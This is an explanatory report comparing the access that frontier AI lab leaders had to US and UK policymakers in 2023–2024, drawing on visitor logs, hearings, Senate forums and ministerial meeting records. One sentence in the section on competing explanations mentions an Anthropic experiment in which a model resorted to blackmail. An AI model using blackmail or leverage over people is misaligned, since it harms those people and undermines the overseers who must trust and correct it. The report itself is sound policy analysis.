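# How much access frontier AI lab leaders had to US and UK policymakers, 2023–2024

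## What is disputed, and which records bear on it

In 2023 and 2024, the heads of a few artificial intelligence (AI) companies met presidents, prime ministers, legislators and officials in the United States and the United Kingdom to discuss AI policy. Most of them ran frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The four frontier labs counted here are OpenAI, which released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022; Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021; Google, including its research arm Google DeepMind; and Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer. Meta, the owner of Facebook, also trained large models and is counted separately.

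Governments had been meeting Google and Microsoft for years. ChatGPT changed what they discussed and brought newer companies into the conversation. Perrigo writes in *Inside Anthropic*, a 2024 profile for TIME magazine, that the chatbot "woke regulators up" to an old worry of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that badly handled AI could be catastrophically risky. Seddiq reported in *Musk, Zuckerberg Lead Parade of Tech Titans to Senate AI Event*, published by Bloomberg Government in September 2023, that members of Congress wanted to get ahead of AI after failing to set safeguards for social media.

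People agree that the meetings took place but disagree about whether anyone else could have got the same access, whether lab leaders got it because of their models or the size of their companies, and whether it changed any decision.

### Access, influence and uniqueness

Access here means a recorded chance to speak to a policymaker. Its value depends on how private the conversation was, how often such conversations happened and how senior the policymaker was. Counting meetings without regard to these differences is misleading, because a twenty-person meeting and an hour alone with a minister each count as one.

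Privacy matters because it limits who can challenge what companies tell policymakers. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, raised this objection to the AI Insight Forums, nine closed sessions that Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer and three colleagues held for senators in autumn 2023. The Washington Examiner's *Schumer AI forum draws ire of Big Tech foes in the Senate* (2023) quotes her as saying that the Senate could already hear from executives at public hearings, where some of them testify under oath and senators ask tough questions. She told reporters that the closed format let companies lobby "without anybody to push back against them". A minister's meeting with a single organisation is more private still, because no rival company, union or academic is in the room. Seniority is harder to weigh, because a junior official who cannot commit a government, as a prime minister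 can, may well write the first draft of a policy.

Influence is a stronger claim than access, because it requires that a policy decision would have been different without the organisation. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, told the Washington Examiner that he had met Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, ahead of a hearing that September. He said testimony from witnesses like Smith had helped inform the AI framework he had just introduced with Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican. The framework would require companies developing AI to register with an independent oversight board. Blumenthal's account is evidence that Smith had access and that the senator found such contact useful. It does not establish whether he and Hawley would have proposed the same board anyway, and their framework was a proposal rather than a policy decision.

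Companies with comparable access also wanted policies that were hard to reconcile. IBM's director of research, Dario Gil, opposed any licensing regime for foundation models, the large models that other products run on, according to Seddiq. In the same year, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was urging governments to create new agencies to control AI.

If the labs saw ministers whom universities and civil society (charities, advocacy groups, consumer bodies and civil rights groups) could not reach, their access was privileged, but it was unique only if other large companies, such as IBM, could not reach those ministers either. Arguments about the labs often compare them only with charities and professors, which cannot establish that their access was unique.

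### Three explanations

Some people at the labs believe that building frontier models gives a company access to policymakers that it could not get any other way, and a few offer this as a reason for a safety-minded company to build them. Anthropic's early case for building them rested mainly on safety research. Its *Core views on AI safety* (March 2023) argues that some dangers may appear only in systems near human level, and that some safety methods work only on large models. It mentions policymakers only briefly. The company hoped its research on AI's effects on society would be useful to them, and if safety proved close to unsolvable, it planned to gather the evidence and "sound the alarm".

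Jack Clark, the co-founder who runs Anthropic's policy work, drew a closer connection in an interview later that year, arguing that policymakers deal badly with hypothetical risks and that a frontier company can show them something worrying in an existing system. Statements from after 2024 go further. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, explaining his move to Anthropic, listed "credibly sharing evidence of danger" and supporting appropriate regulation among the things AI companies are well placed to do. In *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, a 2025 interview by the careers advice group 80,000 Hours, Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, argues that a frontier company can try out policies that regulators might later make compulsory. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment-science team as saying that the point of an experiment in which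 a model resorted to blackmail was "to have something to describe to policymakers".

There is a stronger case than any of these statements makes. Labs know things about unreleased models that outsiders don't. Governments also need the labs' cooperation, since only the companies can change how they train and release their systems. In July 2023, for example, seven AI companies made voluntary commitments on safety, security and transparency at the White House, which a university could not have made for them.

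The part about evidence fits the period badly, though. Amodei told Perrigo in 2024 that if making AI safe proved nearly impossible, he would want "very strong evidence" before telling officials of a clear and present danger. He said such a warning would not be credible at that time. Yet without such evidence, he had testified to senators the summer before, and senior officials were already speaking to him by phone. In 2026 Amodei described growing openness among policymakers after Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, exposed serious cybersecurity risks. Evidence from models may affect what policymakers believe more than whom they agree to see. If models helped lab leaders gain access in 2023, it was probably because ChatGPT was famous and policymakers needed the companies' cooperation.

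A rival explanation is that the access came with corporate size, and that Google, Microsoft or Amazon would have had it anyway. The best evidence for this view comes from the forum's critics. Warren agreed that the access was privileged and objected to it, but she attributed it to money and market power, arguing that "tech billionaires" who wanted rules to protect their "near-monopolies" should lobby in public. Communications Daily's *Musk Backs AI Regulation; Warren, Hawley Criticize Closed AI Forum* (2023) reports the complaint that Schumer had invited the "biggest monopolists in the world". Hawley refused to attend and told reporters that the session was like "a giant cocktail party" for Big Tech (The Washington Times, 2023).

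Hawley made a stronger argument than his cocktail party remark when he told the Washington Examiner that the same executives "did the same thing with social media", a fight in which frontier models had no part. British records contain a similar case. In January 2020, almost three years before ChatGPT, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, Sajid Javid, met Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, at Davos. *Opening up government ministers' meetings with lobbyists*, by mySociety, the charity behind a British freedom-of-information website, found the meeting described as drinks that Pichai hosted before a private dinner.

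Company size does not easily explain the access that the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic had. Anthropic had roughly 50 staff in the summer of 2022, and Perrigo calls it the smallest, youngest and least well-financed of the frontier companies. A year later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, testified in the Senate. The size of the labs' investors may be part of the explanation, since Microsoft backed OpenAI, and Google and Amazon backed Anthropic. However, Amazon announced its investment only in September 2023, two months after Amodei's testimony.

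The Senate organisers rejected the idea that access was exclusive. Schumer promised "high-powered, diverse, but above all, balanced" sessions. The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, which he formed with Senators Mike Rounds, Todd Young and Martin Heinrich, later counted more than 150 experts across the nine forums. The group said it aimed to have academia and civil society in each one, including AI researchers, think tanks, unions and civil rights leaders. Rounds stressed that the guests at the first session "compete with one another" and disagreed about what to do. Young challenged Warren and Hawley to name anyone who was missing. Some of the outsiders also valued the invitation. Maya Wiley, who led a coalition of civil rights groups, told Seddiq that the forum was a chance to bring the industry and the people affected by its products into one discussion.

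Others were less happy with the guest list. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, which promotes open AI development, accepted his invitation and remarked that the list "might not be the most representative and inclusive". Seddiq found mainly industry officials on it, with "a sliver of civil society groups". Evidence from outside Congress partly supports the organisers. According to the Washington Examiner's *Trump White House will not release visitor logs*, the Biden-era logs show Vice President Kamala Harris repeatedly hosting the leaders of left-leaning nonprofits. But a long guest list is evidence of only the lowest level of access, and doesn't show who saw the senators, or the president, alone.

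### What each explanation predicts

The explanations can all be partly true, but they lead to different expectations about who appears in the records.

| Comparison | If models bought the access | If size bought it | If access was widely shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic against larger companies without frontier models, such as IBM | The two labs get more private and more senior meetings | The larger companies do as well or better | Little difference |
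| All the labs against universities and civil society | A wide gap | A wide gap | A narrow gap, even in one-to-one meetings |
| Google and Microsoft before and after ChatGPT | A clear rise in meetings, mostly about AI | Much the same access throughout | A rise that other groups share |

If the labs had much more access than civil society groups, that would be evidence against the view that access was shared, but it would not show whether the labs got it because of their models or their size. Google and Microsoft can't settle that question either, because both are frontier labs and among the largest companies in the world. The evidence therefore has to come mainly from comparing OpenAI and Anthropic with large companies that were behind in AI. Even those comparisons are imperfect. Nvidia makes the chips that AI companies depend on, so officials had reason to see its chief executive about AI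 whatever its size. Amazon owned part of Anthropic and by 2024 was training its own models. IBM is probably the best comparison.

### What visitor logs and meeting returns leave out

The White House visitor log, which the Biden administration published voluntarily, is the main source on access to the US executive branch. The White House's *Visitor Logs* page holds 1,786,410 entries, 843,216 of them for 2023. December was the busiest month in both 2022 and 2023, presumably because of holiday receptions, so an entry alone is weak evidence of a policy discussion.

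Under the White House's *Voluntary disclosure* policy, the log covers only people cleared to enter the White House and two neighbouring office buildings, and official business at the vice president's residence. It does not cover other departments or Congress; Blumenthal's meeting with Smith became public because the senator mentioned it to a reporter. The administration also withheld a small number of "particularly sensitive meetings" and any record whose release would threaten national security. The national security exception could matter for a company like Anthropic, where several staff held security clearances.

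The White House visitor logs omit calls and video meetings. Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington, a watchdog group, asked for virtual meetings to be included, The Washington Times (2021) reported. Roll Call's opinion article *President Biden, open the White House virtual visitor logs* (2021) called for Congress to require it. Amodei, for example, arrived late for an interview with Perrigo in May 2024 because he had to take a call from a "senior government official", and no visitor log would contain that call.

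Even logged visits come with little detail. According to Government Technology, the Obama-era logs recorded the visitor's name, times of entry and exit, destination and sometimes a brief purpose. That list does not include the visitor's employer, so linking visits to companies means matching names. The same article cites a 2013 warning from the Sunlight Foundation, a transparency group, that the system was a security tool and that anyone with a reason to hide a meeting could easily avoid it.

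The log also seems to end early, so visits from the last months of 2024 are probably absent. *June 2024 visitor logs records posted* (2024), which the White House published that October, brought the total to 1,653,271 entries. Only 133,139 more followed before the site became an archive, less than two months' worth at June's rate.

The Ministerial Code requires British ministers to publish their meetings with outside organisations. Unlike the American log, their returns appear to include online events and phone calls. They are slower to come out than the log, though, and mySociety complains that publication typically comes many months after the meeting. Ministers have also left out conversations that they considered private or political. Transparency International UK, an anti-corruption group, has gathered almost 90,000 of the published meetings since 2012 into one database, but it does not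 cover meetings that special advisers or civil servants held without a minister.

What people said in the meetings is even harder to establish. As Chancellor, Rishi Sunak met Barclays "to discuss Financial Services in the UK", according to the published entry, and officials refused a request for details of the discussion. The request about Javid and Pichai produced some redacted emails about arrangements, but a note of the conversation existed and stayed unpublished. Officials commonly cite exemptions for commercial interests and for the formulation of government policy, which cover the papers that might show influence.

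Neither record includes letters. Anthropic's *Our response to the UK Government's internal AI safety policy enquiries* (2023) gives the answers on nine areas of safety that the company sent in a letter dated 5 October, four weeks before the UK government's AI summit at Bletchley Park. The answers are public because Anthropic chose to post them.

These gaps probably hide more of the companies' contact than of a small charity's, because an organisation with a policy team can easily arrange calls, letters and staff-level meetings. The records also omit academics who advise officials informally. Both records list only meetings that happened, so they can't show whether the companies' access was unique, which depends on whether others could get meetings. A university with no entries may have asked and received no reply, or it may never have asked.

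## Access in Washington: the White House and Congress

### Meetings at the White House

On 4 May 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris and nine other senior officials met the chief executives of all four frontier labs: Altman, Amodei, Google's Sundar Pichai and Microsoft's Satya Nadella. The White House (2023) listed no other guests in the account it published that day. The officials included the commerce secretary, the national security adviser, the president's chief of staff and his top economic adviser. President Biden also dropped by.

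The White House described the four companies as "at the forefront of AI innovation", which suggests that it invited them because of their models. But the Associated Press, in a report published by KTVZ, identified Anthropic and OpenAI by their large backers, Google and Microsoft. Neither IBM nor Meta was represented at the meeting.

Officials used the meeting partly to tell the executives to make sure products were safe before release and to press for more openness about the companies' systems. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), a fact sheet on the pledges that followed in July, mentions a later meeting on cybersecurity that the White House held at the companies' request. Meeting records rarely show who asked for a meeting, so this is unusually direct evidence that the labs could get one by asking.

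Groups other than the frontier labs also had access to Biden that summer. On 20 June, he met eight academics and non-profit leaders in San Francisco. The press pool report kept by the American Presidency Project (2023) lists Fei-Fei Li, a co-director of Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, and Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against bias in AI, but nobody from a frontier lab. According to the Los Angeles Times' *In San Francisco, Biden says AI has ‘enormous promise’* (2023), the guests included "some of Big Tech's loudest critics". Biden convened this meeting himself, whereas he had only dropped by the one in May.

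However, Biden had spent the previous day at two fundraisers. The hosts included Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, according to Engadget's *President Biden meets with AI tech leaders in San Francisco*, and Reid Hoffman, an early investor in OpenAI who sat on Microsoft's board. Fundraisers give hosts time with the president that visitor logs don't record, though they aren't policy meetings.

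The White House also met union and civil rights leaders in July. On 3 July, senior officials held a listening session with union leaders, who raised the risks of AI to jobs, health and privacy, the White House (2023) reported. On 12 July, Harris met ten consumer, labour and civil rights leaders, including Maya Wiley and Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, the largest US union federation. Participants described the discussion as substantive in theGrio's *VP Harris meets with leaders on AI and civil rights concerns* (2023).

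The labs had met a more powerful group of officials than the one listed in the White House's *Readout of Vice President Harris's Meeting* (2023). The readout names three officials besides Harris, those responsible for science, domestic policy and gender policy. It lists nobody from national security, commerce or economic policy. Alexandra Reeve Givens, who runs a digital rights group, opened her remarks to Harris by saying she knew they were "short on time", according to the Center for Democracy & Technology's *CDT CEO Joins Vice President Harris Roundtable* (2023). She later told CyberScoop that the White House had given no immediate feedback on attendees' concerns about police use of AI.

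### The voluntary commitments and later bodies

By June, the administration wanted pledges from the companies. Top officials were meeting two or three times a week on AI, according to Federal News Network's *In San Francisco, Biden talks with tech leaders*. On 21 July, Biden announced commitments from seven companies: the four labs, Meta, Amazon and the chatbot start-up Inflection. Yao (2023) reported in *White House, Tech Leaders Agree on Safe AI Practices* that their executives met him privately. Amodei was the only frontier lab chief executive among them. OpenAI sent its president, Greg Brockman, Microsoft sent Brad Smith, and Google sent its head of global affairs, Kent Walker.

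The companies made eight pledges:

- to test systems before release for dangers such as biological and cyber threats, partly with independent experts
- to share information about risks with one another, governments, civil society and academics
- to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that anyone would need to run it
- to help outsiders find and report vulnerabilities
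- to develop watermarks or similar ways of marking AI-generated content
- to report publicly on what their systems can and cannot do
- to research social risks such as bias and loss of privacy
- to build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change

Little is public about how the two sides negotiated this text. The White House said it had "secured" the pledges, and O'Brien and Miller (2023) wrote in the Associated Press report *White House sets AI safeguard agreements* that the administration "brokered" them. Both words suggest officials pushed for the pledges, but neither account explains who drafted them or what the companies refused to accept. The White House listed 20 foreign governments it had consulted on the commitments. It mentioned its meetings with academics, unions and civil rights groups only as part of its wider work on AI.

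The pledges did not specify who would audit the companies or hold them to account. This may mean the companies bargained well, although a voluntary agreement was never likely to include penalties. James Steyer, head of the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, responded that many tech companies do not "walk the walk" on such promises. Steyer had been one of Biden's guests in San Francisco a month earlier, but there is no public sign that he or the other guests saw a draft of the pledges.

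IBM signed the commitments in September, along with Nvidia, the defence software company Palantir and five others, according to Gabby Miller (2023) in *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker*. By then the first seven companies had settled theirs. This is one of the clearest cases in 2023 of the labs having access that IBM lacked, though Amazon and Meta had it too.

On 26 July, five days after the White House announcement, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum. They said it would support safety research, identify good practice and share knowledge with governments, academics and civil society. The Forum gave four of the seven signatories a place to share information, as they had just promised to do. Only companies that developed frontier models could join. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The Forum's best-documented link to the US government was its membership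 of a consortium that the government's AI Safety Institute set up in February 2024. Membership was not privileged access, since the consortium had more than 200 members, including universities and civil society groups.

The Department of Homeland Security was more selective when it appointed an AI Safety and Security Board in April 2024 to advise on AI in critical infrastructure, such as power grids and transport. The board's 22 members included the heads of all four labs and of nine other companies, among them IBM's Arvind Krishna and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. Another six members came from civil society and research, including Wiley, Reeve Givens and Li, and three were public officials. The labs were well represented, but IBM and several of the people who had met Harris and Biden the previous summer also had seats.

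### Visits in the White House log

Two organisations, both critical of Microsoft's ties to the administration, have counted executives' visits in the White House visitor log. The Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative-leaning news service, counted visits from 2021 to at least October 2023 by executives of several companies in *Microsoft President Visited White House Dozens Of Times*. The Foundation for Freedom Online, which campaigns against online censorship, covered only Microsoft and OpenAI in *The List*.

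| Executive | Daily Caller News Foundation | Foundation for Freedom Online |
|---|---|---|
| Brad Smith, Microsoft | 30 | Not given |
| Sundar Pichai, Google | 10 | Not given |
| Satya Nadella, Microsoft | 6 | 7 |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | 6 | 6 |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 6 | Not given |
| Andy Jassy, Amazon | 3 | Not given |
| Mustafa Suleyman, Inflection | 3 | Not given |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | 0 | Not given |

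The counts match for Altman and nearly match for Nadella. The figures for Pichai and Amodei come from one news outlet's count and cannot be checked against the monthly totals on the White House's index page. Both men have unusual names, so a large error seems unlikely. The visit counts include group events, so two of Amodei's six visits were presumably the May meeting and the July announcement.

All six of Altman's visits came after 23 January 2023, when Microsoft and OpenAI announced a multibillion-dollar partnership. Smith was already a regular visitor before ChatGPT's release. He held the first of three small meetings with the deputy national security adviser, Anne Neuberger, in July 2021 and joined a 20-person meeting with Biden in January 2022. But several of his most private meetings came after the release. He saw the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, alone twice in February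 2023 and the head of the National Economic Council, Lael Brainard, in April.

These numbers give some support to both the model and the size explanations. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic each visited twice as often as the head of Amazon, a much larger company, and Zuckerberg did not visit at all. Yet the most frequent visitor by far was the president of a very large company with a long-established policy operation. Personal relations also mattered. Elon Musk, the world's richest person and the owner of an AI start-up, visited once during Biden's term (Fabian, 2024, *Elon Musk has only visited the White House once during Biden’s term*). His relationship with Biden was tense, and he discussed AI with senior aides but did not see the president.

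Neither count covers Krishna or any civil rights leader, so even if every figure is right, the counts cannot show whether the labs' access was unique.

### Altman's contacts and the Senate hearings

Altman was at least as active in Congress. By June 2023 he had been in contact with at least 100 members, according to The New York Times. Many of these contacts were not private, since about 60 House members heard him at a single dinner the night before he testified to the Senate. Still, few company heads reach so many legislators in a few months.

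On 16 May, Altman testified before the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, which Blumenthal chaired. The other witnesses were Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University. On 25 July, Amodei testified with two computer scientists, Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. Both had signed an open letter calling on labs to pause training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Academics had the same formal access as the lab leader at both hearings, and IBM had it at the first.

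Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied all six of the subcommittee's "Oversight of AI" hearings in 2023 and 2024, which produced about 15 hours of testimony. She argues that the technology industry dominated the hearings, and counts ten of the sixteen participants as industry. But her table lists 21 witnesses. Nine of them worked for technology companies at the time, or eleven if we include Marcus and Bengio, whom she classes as both academics and industry. Only Altman, Amodei and Smith represented frontier labs. Google sent no one. Critics and former insiders testified at the final hearing, including William Saunders, who had left OpenAI, and Margaret Mitchell, who had left Google and was chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face.

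Leach is more concerned with the beliefs that witnesses and senators came to share. Sorting their statements by theme, she found three that industry witnesses promoted and senators repeated: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American companies must lead it. She also found that senators dropped the industry's caveats. Altman said AI might one day help cure cancer, but current systems "aren't yet capable" of it. At the next hearing, Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses". At the hearing where Bengio and Russell testified, he also dismissed the idea of a pause, saying "I don't think it's going to happen".

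Her evidence that the senators got these beliefs from industry is weaker. She quotes an Nvidia executive saying that the AI genie was "already out of the bottle" and then Senator Cory Booker using the same image. But Booker spoke at the first hearing and the Nvidia executive at the third, so Booker can't have borrowed it from him. The academics also shared some of the optimism, with Russell putting the cash value of human-level AI at at least $14 quadrillion. Senators may have held many of these beliefs before the hearings, or picked them up in conversations that weren't transcribed.

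### Who attended the AI Insight Forums

A fuller count is possible for the AI Insight Forums because the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group listed every participant in an appendix to its May 2024 policy roadmap. The table shows the four labs' share of the entries in that appendix, alongside Miller's record of which senators attended.

| Forum | Entries | From the four labs | Senators present |
|---|---|---|---|
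| 1. Inaugural | 31 | 6 | More than 65 in all |
| 2. Innovation | 21 | 0 | No full list |
| 3. Workforce | 15 | 1 | No full list |
| 4. High-impact uses | 16 | 1 | No full list |
| 5. Elections | 18 | 2 | 11 besides the hosts, across forums 5 and 6 |
| 6. Privacy and liability | 16 | 0 | See forum 5 |
| 7. Transparency and copyright | 19 | 0 | 5 besides the hosts |
| 8. AI risks | 17 | 2 | 2 besides the hosts |
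| 9. National security | 21 | 1 | 5 besides the hosts |
| Total | 174 | 13 | |

The labs had 13 of the 174 entries, or about 7 per cent. Their share was 19 per cent at the first forum (6 of 31) and 5 per cent afterwards (7 of 143). Meta had another two entries at the first forum and one later. IBM had one, for Krishna at the first forum, and Amazon had none.

Press reports counted 22 participants at the first forum, while the appendix lists 31. Nine organisations each sent two people, such as Pichai and Walker for Google, and the press counted only the principal guest from each. By the press count, the labs had 4 of 22 places, or 18 per cent, almost the same as their share in the appendix. Jack Clark represented Anthropic because Amodei did not attend.

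The overall percentage understates the labs' access, because nearly half of their entries fell on the day in September when two-thirds of the Senate attended. That forum also had about six hours for its 22 principal guests, while the fourth had two hours for sixteen. When the eighth forum took up catastrophic risk in December, the labs sent Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, and Aleksander Mądry, OpenAI's head of preparedness. They and two professors, Bengio and Russell, spoke to the four hosts and, for at least part of the session, two other senators. After September, the forums gave the labs no better access to senators than they gave professors.

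Across the first six forums, Miller counted 108 attendees, again leaving out companions, including 44 from industry, nearly 40 from civil society and 14 from academia. Her civil society figure includes unions and think tanks, some of them friendly to industry, so it overstates the number of independent critics. The balance also shifted from session to session. Miller put high-profile technology figures at about 60 per cent of the first forum. Julia Stoyanovich, a New York University computer scientist who attended the fourth, told Miller she was unhappy that the most visible session was unbalanced but glad that later ones included more diverse voices. The ninth was made up largely of technology and defence companies, with two civil liberties groups and one union also attending.

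Speaking time was also uneven among those invited. Several people at the fourth forum told Miller's publication, Tech Policy Press, that Hoan Ton-That, the head of the facial recognition company Clearview AI, got a notable share of the speaking time. Dominique Harrison, a racial equity consultant at the same session, said there wasn't enough time for her to raise her hand again about bias in banking algorithms.

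Critics objected to the closed format as well as the guest list. Warren, who attended the first forum, called closed sessions for tech giants a "terrible precedent" for making law and asked why the organisers had shut out even the press. Senators also could not question the guests that day.

The organisers replied that the forums supplemented committee hearings, which Schumer considered too slow for AI. They invited every senator and wanted an "unvarnished discussion" in which experts from different fields could challenge one another, with senators moderating. Some sceptics changed their minds, including Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, who had expected "a nothingburger" but said afterwards that she had learned a lot.

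That reply is partly right. Smith testified in public to Blumenthal's subcommittee the day before he attended the first forum, and Altman had done so in May, so for them the closed session did not replace public questioning. Pichai, Nadella and Zuckerberg never appeared in that series of hearings. The organisers also published participants' written statements, including those in the Office of Senator Chuck Schumer's *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*. These give each participant's prepared position, but there is no public transcript of the exchanges between participants, and the organisers closed the sessions mainly for the sake of those exchanges.

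## Access in London: ministers' meetings and the Bletchley summit

### The prime minister's meetings

On 24 May 2023, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. Twenty days earlier, the White House had hosted the heads of the four frontier labs, including Nadella and Pichai, who did not attend Sunak's meeting. According to the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), a joint statement by Sunak and the three executives, they discussed risks ranging from disinformation to "existential threats", and the voluntary measures that labs were considering. The executives agreed to work with the Foundation Model Taskforce, a new government unit with £100 million in initial funding.

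The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments' *Advice Letter* (2025) records that Sunak met Anthropic once as prime minister, at this roundtable, apart from possible contact at large events. The committee, which vetted the jobs that former ministers took, was considering his appointment as a paid senior adviser to Anthropic, 14 months after he left office. Sunak had reason to play down his earlier contact with the company, but the Cabinet Office confirmed that he had never met it one-to-one. He said he would give the pay to charity. The committee concluded that nobody could reasonably see the job as a reward for his decisions in office, but it barred him from lobbying the government for Anthropic until two years after he had left.

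Sunak also took a job at Microsoft. The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments' letter about that job is more informative, because the Cabinet Office supplied a list of his meetings with technology companies. The table gives the entries that mention AI.

| Date | Organisation | Recorded subject |
|---|---|---|
| 13 February 2023 | OpenAI | AI in public services, with a demonstration of a model |
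| 24 May 2023 | OpenAI, at the roundtable | Risks and opportunities of frontier AI |
| 26 May 2023 | Alphabet (Google's parent) and Google UK | AI white paper, regulation and Google's investments |
| 27 July 2023 | Alphabet | AI, digital markets and online safety |
| 6 October 2023 | Samsung | Korean state visit, UK operations and AI |
| 12 October 2023 | Gates Foundation and Breakthrough Energy | Energy projects, an investment summit and AI |
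| 2 November 2023 | Tesla, SpaceX and X | AI development, safety and regulation |
| 28 February 2024 | Dell and Intel | UK investments and AI developments |
| 8 April 2024 | OpenAI | AI safety |
| 8 April 2024 | Andreessen Horowitz | The UK's approach to AI model safety |
| 19 April 2024 | Amazon | The UK as a place for AI investment |
| 1 May 2024 | Eric Schmidt, former head of Google | Current AI technologies |

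The list also includes a 24 April 2023 meeting with OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind that the table omits. This is probably the May roundtable with the wrong date, since the committee's other letter records only one such meeting.

Until October 2023, the only companies recorded as discussing AI with Sunak were frontier labs and Google's parent. Apple, Oracle and Snap also met him in those months, but on subjects such as data protection and maths teaching. This is good evidence that having advanced models helped companies get meetings with him about AI, but not that it was the only way to reach the prime minister. By the following spring, Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, had also discussed the safety of AI models with Sunak, on the same day as OpenAI.

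Access also varied widely between labs. The Cabinet Office said Sunak had met OpenAI one-to-one as well as at roundtables, so the meetings in February 2023 and April 2024 were presumably private. Alphabet had a third meeting, in April 2024, about social media harms. Apart from his separate contacts with Microsoft's co-founder, Bill Gates, Sunak met Microsoft only at conferences, roundtables and networking events, although its president was the most frequent company visitor in the White House counts. Anthropic is never listed as the only company at a meeting, although Snap is.

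The Cabinet Office chose these entries because it considered them relevant to a job at Microsoft, so IBM's absence is only weak evidence that the company could not get a meeting. The list was not meant to cover charities or universities.

### Ministers' meetings at the science department

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) leads on AI policy. *Appendix 1*, a count by the anti-corruption group Spotlight on Corruption, sorts the organisations in DSIT's published meeting records by type. DSIT ministers held 723 meetings under the Conservatives between April 2023 and June 2024. The count also covers July to September 2024, after Labour won the general election, but not the rest of the year. Organisations appear to be counted once for each meeting they attended.

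| Type of organisation | April 2023 to June 2024 | One-to-one | July to September 2024 | One-to-one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 2,071 (83.2%) | 431 | 291 (73.4%) | 76 |
| Academia | 169 (6.8%) | 29 | 36 (9.1%) | 15 |
| Civil society | 74 (3.0%) | 23 | 22 (5.6%) | 10 |
| Think tanks | 21 (0.8%) | 1 | 11 (2.8%) | 0 |
| Trade unions | 7 (0.3%) | 1 | 4 (1.0%) | 0 |

Google had privileged access to DSIT ministers under the Conservatives. It had 23 meetings with them, ten of them one-to-one. DeepMind, which the count lists separately, had 14, seven of them one-to-one. Together they had 17 one-to-one meetings, compared with 23 for all civil society groups in the country combined and 29 for all universities and other academic bodies.

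It is less clear that Google owed this access to its models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft were not among the ten organisations that met ministers most often, so each had at most ten meetings. Apple, which had no frontier model, had eight one-to-one meetings, one more than DeepMind. The trade association techUK topped the list, with 27 meetings in all.

Not all these meetings were about AI. DSIT also covers life sciences and telecoms, which is why the drug companies AstraZeneca and GlaxoSmithKline and the telecoms company BT are in the top ten. Google had other business with the department, such as online safety. The 83.2 per cent figure therefore measures business access to a science and technology department, and the share for AI meetings alone could be higher or lower. The purposes recorded in Sunak's list are a better guide to who talked about AI, but they cover only one politician.

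Business dominated ministers' meetings in other departments too. It made up 92.5 per cent of the organisations that ministers met at the Department for Business and Trade and 87.8 per cent at the energy department over roughly the same period. At the former business department, which was responsible for science until early 2023, the figure was 80.5 per cent from 2019 onwards, mostly before ChatGPT was released. DSIT's ministers therefore met a similar mix of organisations to other ministers, and the arrival of frontier labs explains little of the overall gap between business and other organisations.

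Universities and charities had better access to DSIT's senior officials than to ministers. Academia made up 15.4 per cent of the organisations these officials met, and civil society 13.7 per cent. The University of Cambridge and the Royal National Institute for Deaf People had eight one-to-one meetings each, and Google had five. Counting only ministers' meetings therefore understates academics' access.

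Under Labour, business's share of DSIT ministers' meetings with a single outside organisation fell from 83 per cent (431 of 521) to 66 per cent (76 of 115), while civil society's share rose from 4 to 9 per cent. The Labour figures cover only one summer quarter, which is a small sample, and new ministers tend to hold a lot of introductory meetings. The business share also fell in the business and energy departments, so the change probably had more to do with a new government than with AI.

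### Who went to Bletchley Park

The AI Safety Summit on 1 and 2 November 2023, attended by about 150 people, was the largest gathering of AI companies and governments in Britain during these two years. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) list of confirmed attendees has 46 academic and civil society bodies, 40 industry and related bodies, 27 foreign governments and seven multilateral organisations. The four frontier labs account for five entries because Google and Google DeepMind appear separately. Those five entries are about 6 per cent of the 86 academic, civil society and industry bodies, close to the labs' 7 per cent share at the Senate's AI Insight Forums.

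The categories are loose, as they were in the Senate. The academic and civil society group includes the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government research funder, and the Partnership on AI, which technology companies helped to found. The industry group includes Apollo Research, which studies AI safety, and techUK. Several non-profits, such as the Centre for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute, worked mainly on extreme risks, but well-known critics of the industry also came, including the Algorithmic Justice League and the AI Now Institute. No trade union was on the list, although unions had taken part in the Senate forums.

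Large companies without frontier models, including IBM, Nvidia, Salesforce and Sony, also attended. UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) found that half of the 40 industry bodies had their headquarters in the United States.

The labs sent senior people to the Bletchley summit. Discerning Data's *Bletchley Park AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) lists Altman, Hassabis, Microsoft's Brad Smith, Elon Musk and Adam Selipsky, the head of Amazon's cloud business, as attendees. Mustafa Suleyman of Inflection also attended. Amodei gave a speech on the first day about Anthropic's policy for managing the risks of more powerful models, according to a company post quoted by DailyAI.

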